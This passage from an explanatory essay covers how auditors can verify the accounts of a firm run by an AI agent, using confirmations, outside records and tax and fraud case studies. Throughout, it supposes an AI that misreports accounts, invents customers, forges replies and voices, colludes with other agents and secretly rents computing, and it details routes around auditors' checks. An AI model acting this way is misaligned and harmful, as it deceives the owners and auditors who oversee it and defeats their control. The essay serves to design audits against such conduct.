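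| 180 | 95% | 21% |
| 400 | 100% | 41% |

Writing to all 400 customers would then work no better than writing to 40 would if invented customers could not reply. The nine-in-ten figure is an assumption, and if a single AI writes all the replies, most of them would probably succeed or fail together. Still, an auditor with limited time may do better to authenticate 40 replies properly than to collect 400 emails.

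A customer's failure to answer the first request is weak evidence that the customer is invented. If 40% of real customers ignore that request and invented ones never answer, a silent customer in this example has about a 3% chance of being invented, up from 1.25% before the auditor asked. If reminders reduce the share of real customers who stay silent to 10%, the chance rises to about 11%. That is high enough to justify a visit or a search of public records, though most of the silent customers are still real.

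An AI that has invented customers may have them answer confirmation requests promptly so that none go unanswered. ISA 505 partly anticipates this, warning that either more or fewer replies than expected can point to a fraud risk the auditor had missed.

### Asking about what the books leave out

Most confirmations, like other tests that start from the books, test occurrence better than completeness. A customer can deny owing $40,000, but the auditor won't write to a lender the ledger doesn't mention. Customers also have little reason to report that the firm has recorded less than they owe.

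AS 2310 lists amounts owed to suppliers and other debts among the areas where confirmations can test completeness. This works only if the auditor doesn't choose recipients by the size of the recorded debt. A supplier that sold the firm goods every month but has a recorded balance of zero is a good candidate. The auditor can find such suppliers in the bank's list of payments and send each a blank form asking what the firm owes, so the answer doesn't depend on the ledger.

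Banks can help more, because one reply can cover the firm's whole relationship with the bank. But if the auditor asks about only one account, the bank may answer only about that one. Under AS 2310, auditors should consider also asking the bank about credit lines, other debts and guarantees. They can also ask it to list every account in the firm's name, including closed ones and those with a zero balance. If the wholesaler's AI had opened a second account or borrowed money at the same bank, the reply would reveal it.

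A bank's confirmation would not show an account at another bank. The auditor can look for transfers to such an account in the records of known accounts, and can ask customers which account they paid into. If a customer names an unfamiliar bank, the auditor can write to that bank too. These checks can still miss an account that received money only from sources the auditor doesn't know about, or one that the AI opened in another company's name.

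### Customers an agent has set up

A human forger who invents a customer has to keep up the pretence whenever an auditor writes, but an AI can give each invented customer a website, a mailbox, an order history and a contact who answers questions at any hour. To check that a customer is real, the auditor can look for it in a company register, compare its founding date with the date of its first order, visit its premises and ask who owns it. Under AS 2310, auditors should also consider what they know about a counterparty's motives and independence before relying on its answer.

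These checks would probably catch a customer that consists of a mailbox and a website. A registered company with a real director would be harder to catch. The sole director of another Singapore company went to prison for four weeks for signing letters to Wirecard without reasonable diligence, according to Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024). The company's real owner was the businessman convicted over the Citadelle letters. An AI with a budget could likewise pay a person to serve as director, and a search of the register would find a genuine company and a real person's name.

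The auditor then has to test whether the business makes sense. A real customer that bought $40,000 of goods can usually say where it stored them and whom it sold them to, and the auditor can check those answers with other outsiders. A shell company can also give answers, but every new detail gives the auditor another party to contact.

### Counterparties run by other agents

Real customers may also use AI agents to answer their mail, which could improve confirmations. An agent can search a year of invoices in seconds and reply without delay, sending a full list instead of ticking a box. If most customers replied, auditors would have less reason to use the exception in AS 2310 for those who don't.

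An agent answering a confirmation request might agree to whatever figure the request contains, because of the same tendency to please that has led agents to invent documents. The simplest protection is a blank form, which omits the figure so that the agent has to supply it. The auditor can also ask for details the agent has to look up, such as the invoice numbers and the expected payment date.

Deliberate cooperation is a more serious problem, since agents running competing businesses have already fixed prices and swapped sham sales in simulations. The wholesaler's AI could ask a customer's AI to confirm the $40,000 and promise to cancel the invoice in January. The customer would lose nothing, and the reply would come from the customer's own address with a valid signature. Under AS 2310, auditors should consider asking the counterparty to confirm the terms of a complex or unusual transaction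 if it carries a significant risk and they have reason to suspect a side agreement, but an agent that agreed to lie about the debt can also lie about the side agreement.

It therefore helps to ask a person who has something to lose. When auditors see a risk of fraud, AS 2310 refers them to another US standard, which gives the option of sending the request to a specific person within the organisation. A finance director who signs a false confirmation risks prosecution, as the Singapore cases show, and may stop an agent from making such a promise. That protection weakens if the director asks the same agent for the answer and signs it unread. The auditor can also wait to see whether the money arrives. An invoice cancelled in January or an unpaid debt contradicts the confirmation, but by then the auditor may have signed the opinion.

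### Contact lists and permissions from the audited system

At Peregrine, the company's staff supplied the name and the envelope. An AI that keeps the customer file would supply all the names, addresses and telephone numbers. The auditor should find each address independently and compare it with the AI's list, rather than follow the natural course of importing the whole list into a confirmation service. A difference may just mean that a customer has moved, but a false address is a clue that the records may have been falsified.

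Last year's audit file is not a safe source of addresses if the same AI supplied them. For banks, the auditor should be able to use a regulator's public register instead. Small customers are harder to verify, because a sole trader may have no public contact details, leaving the auditor with only a mobile number that the AI provided.

The auditor should also avoid telling the AI which customers are in the sample. If the auditor requests contact details for only the 40 sampled customers, the request reveals which replies the AI may need to prepare. The auditor can keep the sample hidden by requesting details for all 400 customers.

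Some counterparties reply to an auditor only if the company's managers authorise it, and ISA 505 requires auditors to allow for this. According to the CFTC, Peregrine's bank had a note on its system, made at Wasendorf's request, that no balance confirmations were authorised for the account. An AI that administers the firm's banking could leave a similar instruction, or have the bank send every query to the AI. A human owner or director should therefore give the authorisation to the bank in person, and the bank should have a contact for the account other than the AI. If the auditor gets direct access to the account, the bank should issue the login to the auditor, since an AI that creates the login can choose which accounts it shows. After Peregrine, the NFA proposed requiring brokers to give regulators view-only access to customer account balances, so that a regulator could check them at any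 time without asking the firm or the bank.

### False voices and documents

Parmalat's forgery was a single letter. An AI can produce a letter in a bank's style, a reply in the same email thread and a voice like the branch manager's, all consistent with one another. The fake voice undermines the telephone check in ISA 505 if the auditor calls a number printed on the reply or treats an incoming call as proof. Two of the warning signs in AS 2310, a missing signature and a missing copy of the original request, are also less useful because a forger can easily supply both. A reply from the wrong address is still a warning sign, but only if the auditor found the right address independently.

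Auditors can respond by choosing the channel themselves, such as by calling the bank's published number and asking the switchboard for the relevant department. A cloned voice doesn't help a forger who can't answer calls to that number. Meeting someone at the branch is slower, but worth considering when one account holds most of a company's cash.

A digital signature is better still, because a forger would need the bank's secret key. ISA 505 mentions signatures, encryption and checks that a website is authentic as ways to establish who sent an electronic reply. The auditor has to get the bank's public key from the bank or an authority the bank uses. Otherwise a forger could supply a false key, as Peregrine supplied a false address. Signed receipts would give the same protection against forgery for any customers and suppliers that issue them.

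Authentication establishes which account or key sent a message, but not who was using it. The businessman in the Citadelle case claimed that a hacker had sent the messages from his email and Telegram accounts, and the court convicted him only after a trial. If a counterparty's AI holds the signing key, its reply may carry a valid signature even though no person there saw the question. Authentication also does not establish that a message is true, and the letter in the Citadelle case would have been false even if it had been authenticated.

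### Three false records put to outsiders

At the wholesaler, the auditor asks the bank for the balance of every account in the firm's name. The bank reports $170,000, but the books show $200,000. The AI might say a $30,000 transfer from a customer is still on its way. The auditor can test this by checking whether the bank receives the money in the next few days. When nothing arrives, the auditor asks the bank for its list of payments and finds the payment the AI left out of the books.

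The balance exposed this omission because nothing offset it. If the AI had also left out a $30,000 receipt from a customer, the bank's balance would have matched the books. Asking the bank for the transactions as well would have revealed both missing entries.

For the $40,000 sale, the auditor looks up the customer before writing to it. If no such company exists, the search may settle the question without a letter. If the AI has set up a real company, the auditor may receive a prompt, properly signed reply that agrees with the books. The auditor then contacts the carrier named on the delivery note, at an address the auditor found, and asks what it delivered. The AI would then need a second outsider to lie, or would have to claim that the customer collected the goods. A stock count could still find the goods in the warehouse in that case.

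An ordinary confirmation does not reveal the false description of the $25,000 bill. The firm paid the bill, so the supplier truthfully replies that nothing is outstanding, which matches the ledger. To find the false description, the auditor has to get the payee's name from the bank, look up its address, and ask what it sold for the $25,000, without mentioning packaging. ISA 505 allows questions about the terms of a transaction as well as balances, but an auditor with hundreds of paid bills would need a reason to ask about this one. The payee's name in the bank's record might provide that reason, if it shows that the supposed box supplier rents out computers.

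## Independent data sources

A confirmation depends on whoever answers the auditor's question. Other evidence exists before the auditor asks, because outsiders collected it for their own reasons, without having to assess the firm's accounts. For example, an electricity company meters power to bill for it, and a customs office records imports to charge duty.

### Records that outsiders already hold

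| Source | Who collects it | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card and online payments | The payment processor | Date and amount of each sale and refund | Cash, bank transfers, and what the customer received |
| Cleared invoices | The tax authority | Seller, buyer, amount, tax and the seller's description | Sales without an invoice, and whether anyone delivered |
| Customs filings | The customs office, from the trader's declaration | Type, quantity and declared value of goods crossing a border | Domestic trade and most services |
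| Electricity bills | The power company | Power used at one site | What the power was for, and machines elsewhere |
| Cloud-computing bills | The computing provider | Type of machine, hours of use and data stored | Why the customer ran its programs |
| Physical counts | Whoever visits the site | Goods or customers present at the time | Who owns the goods, and anything stored elsewhere |
| Satellite images | The satellite's operator | Buildings, vehicles and outdoor stock | Anything under a roof, or under cloud for ordinary cameras |

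Some of these sources are less independent than they look. The importer or its agent fills in the customs declaration, and officers inspect only some shipments. The payer writes the reference on a bank transfer, and a cloud customer can choose the project labels that appear on its bill. If the AI at the example wholesaler wrote "packaging" as both the transfer reference and the project label, the auditor would see that word on a genuine bank statement and a genuine cloud bill.

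Combining sources can reveal more than any one of them. For a wholesaler, the goods that left the warehouse must satisfy

goods that left = opening stock + goods received − closing stock

Suppose the auditor counted $100,000 of stock at the start of the period and $128,000 at the end, and supplier and customs records show that $300,000 of goods arrived in between. Then $272,000 of goods left. If the ledger records $300,000 of goods leaving, the $28,000 difference is the cost of the goods in the invented $40,000 sale. The AI could remove the difference by sending $28,000 of goods to a rented storeroom, but it would need a carrier and a landlord, and both keep records.

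### Invoices that pass through the Italian tax agency

In Italy, suppliers must send invoices through the Sistema di Interscambio, an exchange that checks each file for the tax agency and forwards it to the customer. In many other countries, suppliers send invoices directly to customers. Italy introduced the requirement for invoices between domestic businesses in January 2019 and extended it to the last group of very small firms in January 2024. An EU reform adopted in March 2025 makes it easier for other member states to do the same, and will require digital reporting of sales between businesses in different EU countries from July 2030.

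The exchange checks the file's format, whether the tax numbers exist, and whether the invoice is a duplicate. An invoice that fails counts as never issued. The exchange does not check whether the goods exist. Sellers have 12 days after an ordinary sale to send the invoice, so the system is not quite real-time. Shops mostly report sales to consumers through electronic tills. Since 2026 they have had to register which card terminals they use with each till, which lets the agency compare card payments with recorded sales.

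If the example wholesaler were Italian, the repair firm's $30,000 invoice would be in the exchange even though the AI left the payment out of the ledger. A domestic computing supplier's $25,000 invoice would be there too, with the supplier's own description, while the AI's packaging invoice would be missing. An auditor could find both problems by comparing the ledger with the list on the agency's own website.

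The AI would need a real tax number for the customer to put the invented sale's $40,000 invoice through the exchange, and the wholesaler would owe $8,800 in value-added tax at Italy's standard rate of 22%. If the AI used an unrelated business's number, that business would find an invoice it didn't recognise. But if the AI had set up the customer itself, the customer could claim the $8,800 back, and all the records would match.

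The exchange is a much weaker independent source for purchases from foreign suppliers, because they don't send their invoices through it. An Italian business that buys computing from an Irish provider has to submit its own document describing the purchase. At an AI-run firm, the AI would write that document, so the tax agency's record of the purchase would come from the AI under audit.

Invoices also reveal a lot about private life. For that reason, Italy keeps bills for patients' medical treatment out of the exchange.

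### Counting customers at Luckin Coffee

A physical stock count doesn't rely on documents, but a forger can still stage what the counter sees. In the American salad oil scandal of 1963, a company borrowed against tanks that supposedly held vegetable oil but held mostly water, with enough oil on top to fool inspectors. Satellite images are harder to stage and can cover hundreds of sites cheaply. They can show that a factory was never built or that no lorries visit a depot, but not what is in a wholesaler's boxes.

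The best-known recent count concerned Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain that listed its shares in the United States in May 2019 and sold nearly everything through its own app. At the end of January 2020, a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls) published an anonymous report, *Luckin Coffee* (2020). According to the report, 92 full-time and 1,418 part-time workers filmed customers from opening to closing at 620 of the chain's roughly 4,500 stores.

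The investigators discarded any day with more than ten minutes of missing video, and staff asked some of the workers to leave. Only 54% of attempts succeeded, leaving 981 days of store traffic and 11,260 hours of video. The average was 251.2 orders on a weekday and 199.4 on a weekend day. Some stores close at weekends, so the average store opened for 1.79 weekend days a week:

orders per store per day = (5 × 251.2 + 1.79 × 199.4) / 7 ≈ 230

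At 1.14 items per order, each store sold about 263 items a day. Luckin had reported 444 for the third quarter of 2019, and its forecast for the fourth quarter implied 483 to 506.

The workers filmed in the fourth quarter, so the comparison with the third quarter assumes that traffic had not fallen sharply in between. New stores were also underrepresented in the sample, though this probably helped Luckin if older stores were busier. The investigators also calculated from 25,843 customer receipts that Luckin had overstated its average price by at least 12.3%. Data from a company that tracks advertising suggested that Luckin had overstated its advertising costs too.

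Luckin denied the allegations, and its shares recovered by mid-February. In early April it announced that an internal investigation had found about 2.2 billion yuan ($315 million) of invented sales. The case study *Luckin Coffee* (Vagle, Stapleton and Taylor, 2021) reports that restated accounts later showed third-quarter revenue had been inflated by 83%. The short seller had no access to the books, but its estimates for items and price together imply a similar figure, about 90%.

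The count alone did not settle the matter. According to the SEC's *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million Penalty* (2020), the misconduct came to light during the annual external audit. It is hard to know how much the report influenced that audit, which finished after the video was public.

Filming stores across the Luckin chain took 1,510 people, an expense only an investor with a large bet would take on, and it recorded thousands of customers without their consent. A single warehouse is much cheaper to count. An auditor could also ask for video from a firm's own security cameras, as the short seller's report suggested for Luckin. At an AI-run firm, the AI might control those cameras, so the auditor would do better to post a person or camera outside the gate.

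### Taxpayers whose income others report

Most of the evidence on whether outside data make reports more honest comes from tax research. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

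Evasion was close to zero on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported to the tax authority, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to report more of their self-reported income. They had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was little left to correct. This difference is what one would expect if people are honest mainly where they would be caught, but it does not prove that outside reports caused the honesty, because wages differ from self-employed earnings in other ways too.

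*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) tested a similar idea on companies in Chile. A company there pays value-added tax (VAT) on its sales minus its purchases, so a business customer wants a receipt to deduct the cost. That receipt is also evidence of the seller's income. Consumers can't deduct anything, so they have less reason to ask for a receipt, and the paper trail ends with them.

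The first experiment covered 445,734 firms. The tax authority wrote to about 102,000 of them, chosen at random, saying that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Over the next four months, the letter raised the median firm's VAT by 7.6% compared with firms that received no letter. A letter about the authority's website had no such effect, so firms were responding to the threat of an audit rather than to receiving a letter.

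Among firms that sold to both consumers and businesses, the letter raised by 1.33 percentage points the share that declared higher consumer sales than a year earlier. For sales to other businesses, the increase was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Pomeranz infers that firms had already been more honest about sales that also appeared in another firm's books. This inference is plausible but indirect, because the letter might have made firms think about consumer sales in particular.

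A second experiment tested the mechanism. The authority picked 5,600 very small firms that it suspected of evasion and told a random half that an audit was coming. It later audited some of the firms and recorded whom they had traded with before the warning. The warned firms' suppliers became about 4 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, but there was no such change among their customers. This fits the theory, because a firm that expects an audit wants receipts for its purchases, and its suppliers then have to declare those sales. Because of administrative delays and an earthquake, the authority audited only about 27% of the firms, though warned and unwarned firms were about equally likely to be audited.

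Most Chilean firms kept their records in handwritten books that the tax authority saw only during an audit. The paper trail therefore worked without routine checks, as long as firms believed that somebody might check it. Chile also stamped and numbered every receipt, so a firm had to explain any missing number. Such numbering helps show that records are complete, provided the firm doesn't print the receipts itself.

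### Higher revenue and higher costs in Ecuador

*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) shows how outside data can fail. Ecuador's tax authority estimated each company's revenue from its customers' purchase records, card sales, exports and bank interest. These sources leave out most cash sales to consumers, so the estimate was usually too low. Even so, 24% of company tax returns declared less revenue than the estimate.

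In 2011 and 2012, the authority emailed almost 8,000 notices asking companies with such mismatches to correct old returns. Only 11% to 19% did so, depending on the year of the return. Some emails never arrived, but most companies apparently ignored them. The law allowed prosecution for ignoring a notice only if an official had delivered it by hand, which the authority couldn't afford to do on that scale.

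Companies that did raise their revenue also raised their costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar. One sample notice gave the authority's estimate as $255,300 and the company's figure as $190,500, a gap of $64,800. The table applies the average response to that gap, with tax at 25% of the profit left after employees receive their 15% share.

| | Revenue corrected, costs unchanged | Average response |
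|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | $64,800 | $60,264 |
| Extra costs | $0 | $57,853 |
| Extra profit | $64,800 | $2,411 |
| Extra tax | $13,770 | $512 |

Carrillo and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the companies were just correcting mistakes. 28% of the companies that received notices had originally declared no revenue. The added costs were also often hard to check, and the line that companies changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs". Some of the added costs may still have been real, since companies that hide sales sometimes hide purchases too.

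The first round of notices mentioned only a mismatch, while the next two gave the authority's figure. Companies that saw the figure and raised their revenue closed about 93% of the gap, and more than a third of those that filed a correction matched the figure exactly. In the first round, companies closed only 36% of the gap. The rounds covered different years, so the comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that companies aimed to match what the authority could already prove.

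An auditor should get the AI's final figures before showing it any outside data. If the auditor tells the AI that bank records show a $30,000 payment missing from the ledger, the AI can add that payment with a description that nobody else can check. If the auditor first asks for a complete list of payments, they can see whether the AI discloses this one and any others missing from the ledger.

### Who picks and pays the checker

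Outside data are also less useful if the firm under audit chooses who collects them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors often charged less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some never took them.

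The researchers and the state's pollution regulator randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group went on choosing and paying its auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Factories in the first group typically paid 24,000. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the new auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose figures were closest to the engineers' earned more.

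Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard, and many of these fell just below the limit. The new system cut these false readings by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so better hiring alone does not explain the improvement. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

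Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. With a higher fee alone, for example, an auditor could still make up the numbers, and random checks do little if factories can keep rehiring lenient auditors.

If an AI-run firm chooses its own auditor, the AI can search thousands of past audit reports to find the most lenient auditor. It can choose the company that counts its stock or the laboratory that tests its goods in the same way. A human owner, a lender or a regulator should choose and pay them instead, and have someone else repeat a few of the checks. This would cost more, as it did in Gujarat, where auditors paid the low market price did very little measuring.

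### What carries over to a firm without human managers

All of these studies and cases concern people or firms run by people. The findings about auditors probably carry over best to AI agents, because the auditor may still be human and would face the same temptation to please the client. An AI trying to report a particular profit would also have to do what the Ecuadorian companies did: if one figure is set by a meter or a bank, it has to adjust another. It can find a believable place for the adjustment faster than an accountant can.

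The deterrent effect is less certain. Danish taxpayers and Chilean shopkeepers had something to lose in an audit. In CoffeeBench, a warning about an external auditor did stop AI agents from making sham sales, but nobody seems to have tested how an AI that keeps its own books responds to outside data. Companies in Ecuador apparently underestimated what the tax authority could find out, but an AI could read the authority's published rules and work out which transactions the authority sees.

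An AI-run firm also has few employees who might inform on it. Pomeranz discusses a theory that large firms evade less tax because any of their workers could report them. As the theory predicts, small Chilean firms reacted more strongly to the letters than large ones. But small firms also make a larger share of their sales to consumers, and almost two-thirds of the difference disappeared in one analysis that accounted for this. Losing potential informers may therefore matter less than losing a paper trail.

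Tax studies also deal mainly with firms that want to understate their profits, whereas an AI with a profit target may have an incentive to overstate them. VAT helps expose hidden sales because the buyer wants a receipt, but an invented sale gives the supposed buyer an extra deduction and no reason to object. The seller must pay tax on the invented sale, but Luckin's managers were willing to bear much larger costs to impress investors.

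### Ways around outside data

The Ecuadorian companies moved their misstatement to a line that nobody else observed. The SEC alleged that Luckin employees did something similar, hiding more than $300 million of invented sales partly by inflating expenses by more than $190 million. The extra costs made the false revenue look less profitable and gave the company a reason to send money out. An auditor who has outside data on sales should therefore spend more time on costs, especially vague ones such as consulting and administration. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that governments could allow tax deductions only for costs that are easy to verify. A firm's owner could similarly cap what the AI may spend under headings that no outsider can check.

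Another method is to deal through a separate company. Parties connected to Luckin bought coffee vouchers in bulk, and according to Vagle and colleagues, Luckin returned the money by buying raw materials and marketing services. Real money moved in both directions, so bank records alone could make the sales look genuine. The short seller's count avoided this problem because the voucher buyers did not collect coffee at the stores.

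The wholesaler's AI could do the same with a company it controls through a paid director. It could send that company $40,000 for "market research" and receive $40,000 back as payment for goods. The auditor can look for pairs of payments that roughly cancel out and then check who owns the companies involved. Privacy rules can slow the ownership check. In 2022, the EU's highest court struck down general public access to registers of companies' real owners, although people with a legitimate interest can still apply for access.

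A firm can also pass outside data to the auditor through its own systems. The SEC alleged that Luckin's employees created a fake database of the company's operations and altered bank records. At an AI-run firm, temperature or stock sensors might send their readings to a server that the AI administers. As with bank data, the auditor should get sensor readings and card sales directly from the companies that collect them, and check that the data cover every site and account.

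The fourth method requires no false data, because the firm buys something real from a real supplier at a normal price and then uses it for a purpose it doesn't disclose.

### What the $25,000 was for

Once the bank's records and the supplier's invoice show that the $25,000 paid for computing, the AI might apologise, correct the entry and say that it wanted to forecast demand. The ledger would then have the right amount, payee and category, but the auditor would still not know what the computers did.

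Suppose the supplier charged $2.50 an hour for each AI chip, so the payment bought 10,000 chip-hours. Its usage records might show 16 chips running for about 26 days. The bill would be the same whether the chips were used to forecast demand or to run extra copies of the AI, train another model, mine cryptocurrency or do work for another company.

An electricity bill would not help, because the chips were in the supplier's building. If the AI had bought chips and run them in the warehouse, the meter would have recorded about 10,000 extra kilowatt-hours, assuming roughly one kilowatt per chip including the rest of the server. This would show that something unusual was running there, but not why.

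The auditor can start by checking whether the AI's explanation accounts for the amount of computing. If the AI bought forecasts, it should be able to produce them, along with the program and sales data behind them. An independent engineer could run the same program on the same data. If that took 40 chip-hours, 9,960 would still be unaccounted for. The AI might say it tried hundreds of versions, which is common in this kind of work, so the engineer would also need to see the results of those trials. The engineer could rerun a few chosen at random to check that the AI didn't invent the results afterwards.

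Better evidence comes from the supplier, whose records can show who opened the account, when each machine started and which network addresses exchanged data with it. Large transfers to an unknown company would be hard to reconcile with a forecast for the wholesaler. A copy of the machines' disks would be the most direct evidence because it would contain the programs and files. But suppliers often delete disks when a rental ends, and they generally promise not to read their customers' data. If the AI encrypted the files and holds the only key, the supplier could not read them.

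The owner therefore has to arrange for this evidence before the AI rents anything. They could open the computing account personally, have the supplier keep disk copies for a year, and let the AI run only programs that a person has approved. Storage costs money, and the copies might contain customers' details, so it makes sense to keep them only for rentals above a certain size. A $10,000 threshold would cover this payment, but the AI could avoid it by splitting the payment into three smaller ones unless the threshold applied to the monthly total.

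Even a full copy of the disks shows what the computers did more clearly than why they did it. A program that predicts which products will sell could serve the wholesaler or a competitor that the AI secretly advises. The auditor would check who received the forecasts and whether the wholesaler's orders changed afterward. The AI's instructions and messages from that time could also help, if someone other than the AI kept them. If the forecasts went only to the wholesaler and its buying followed them, the program was probably meant for the wholesaler. If nobody at the firm used them, the auditor still doesn't know the purpose of the purchase, even with the correct amount, payee and category.
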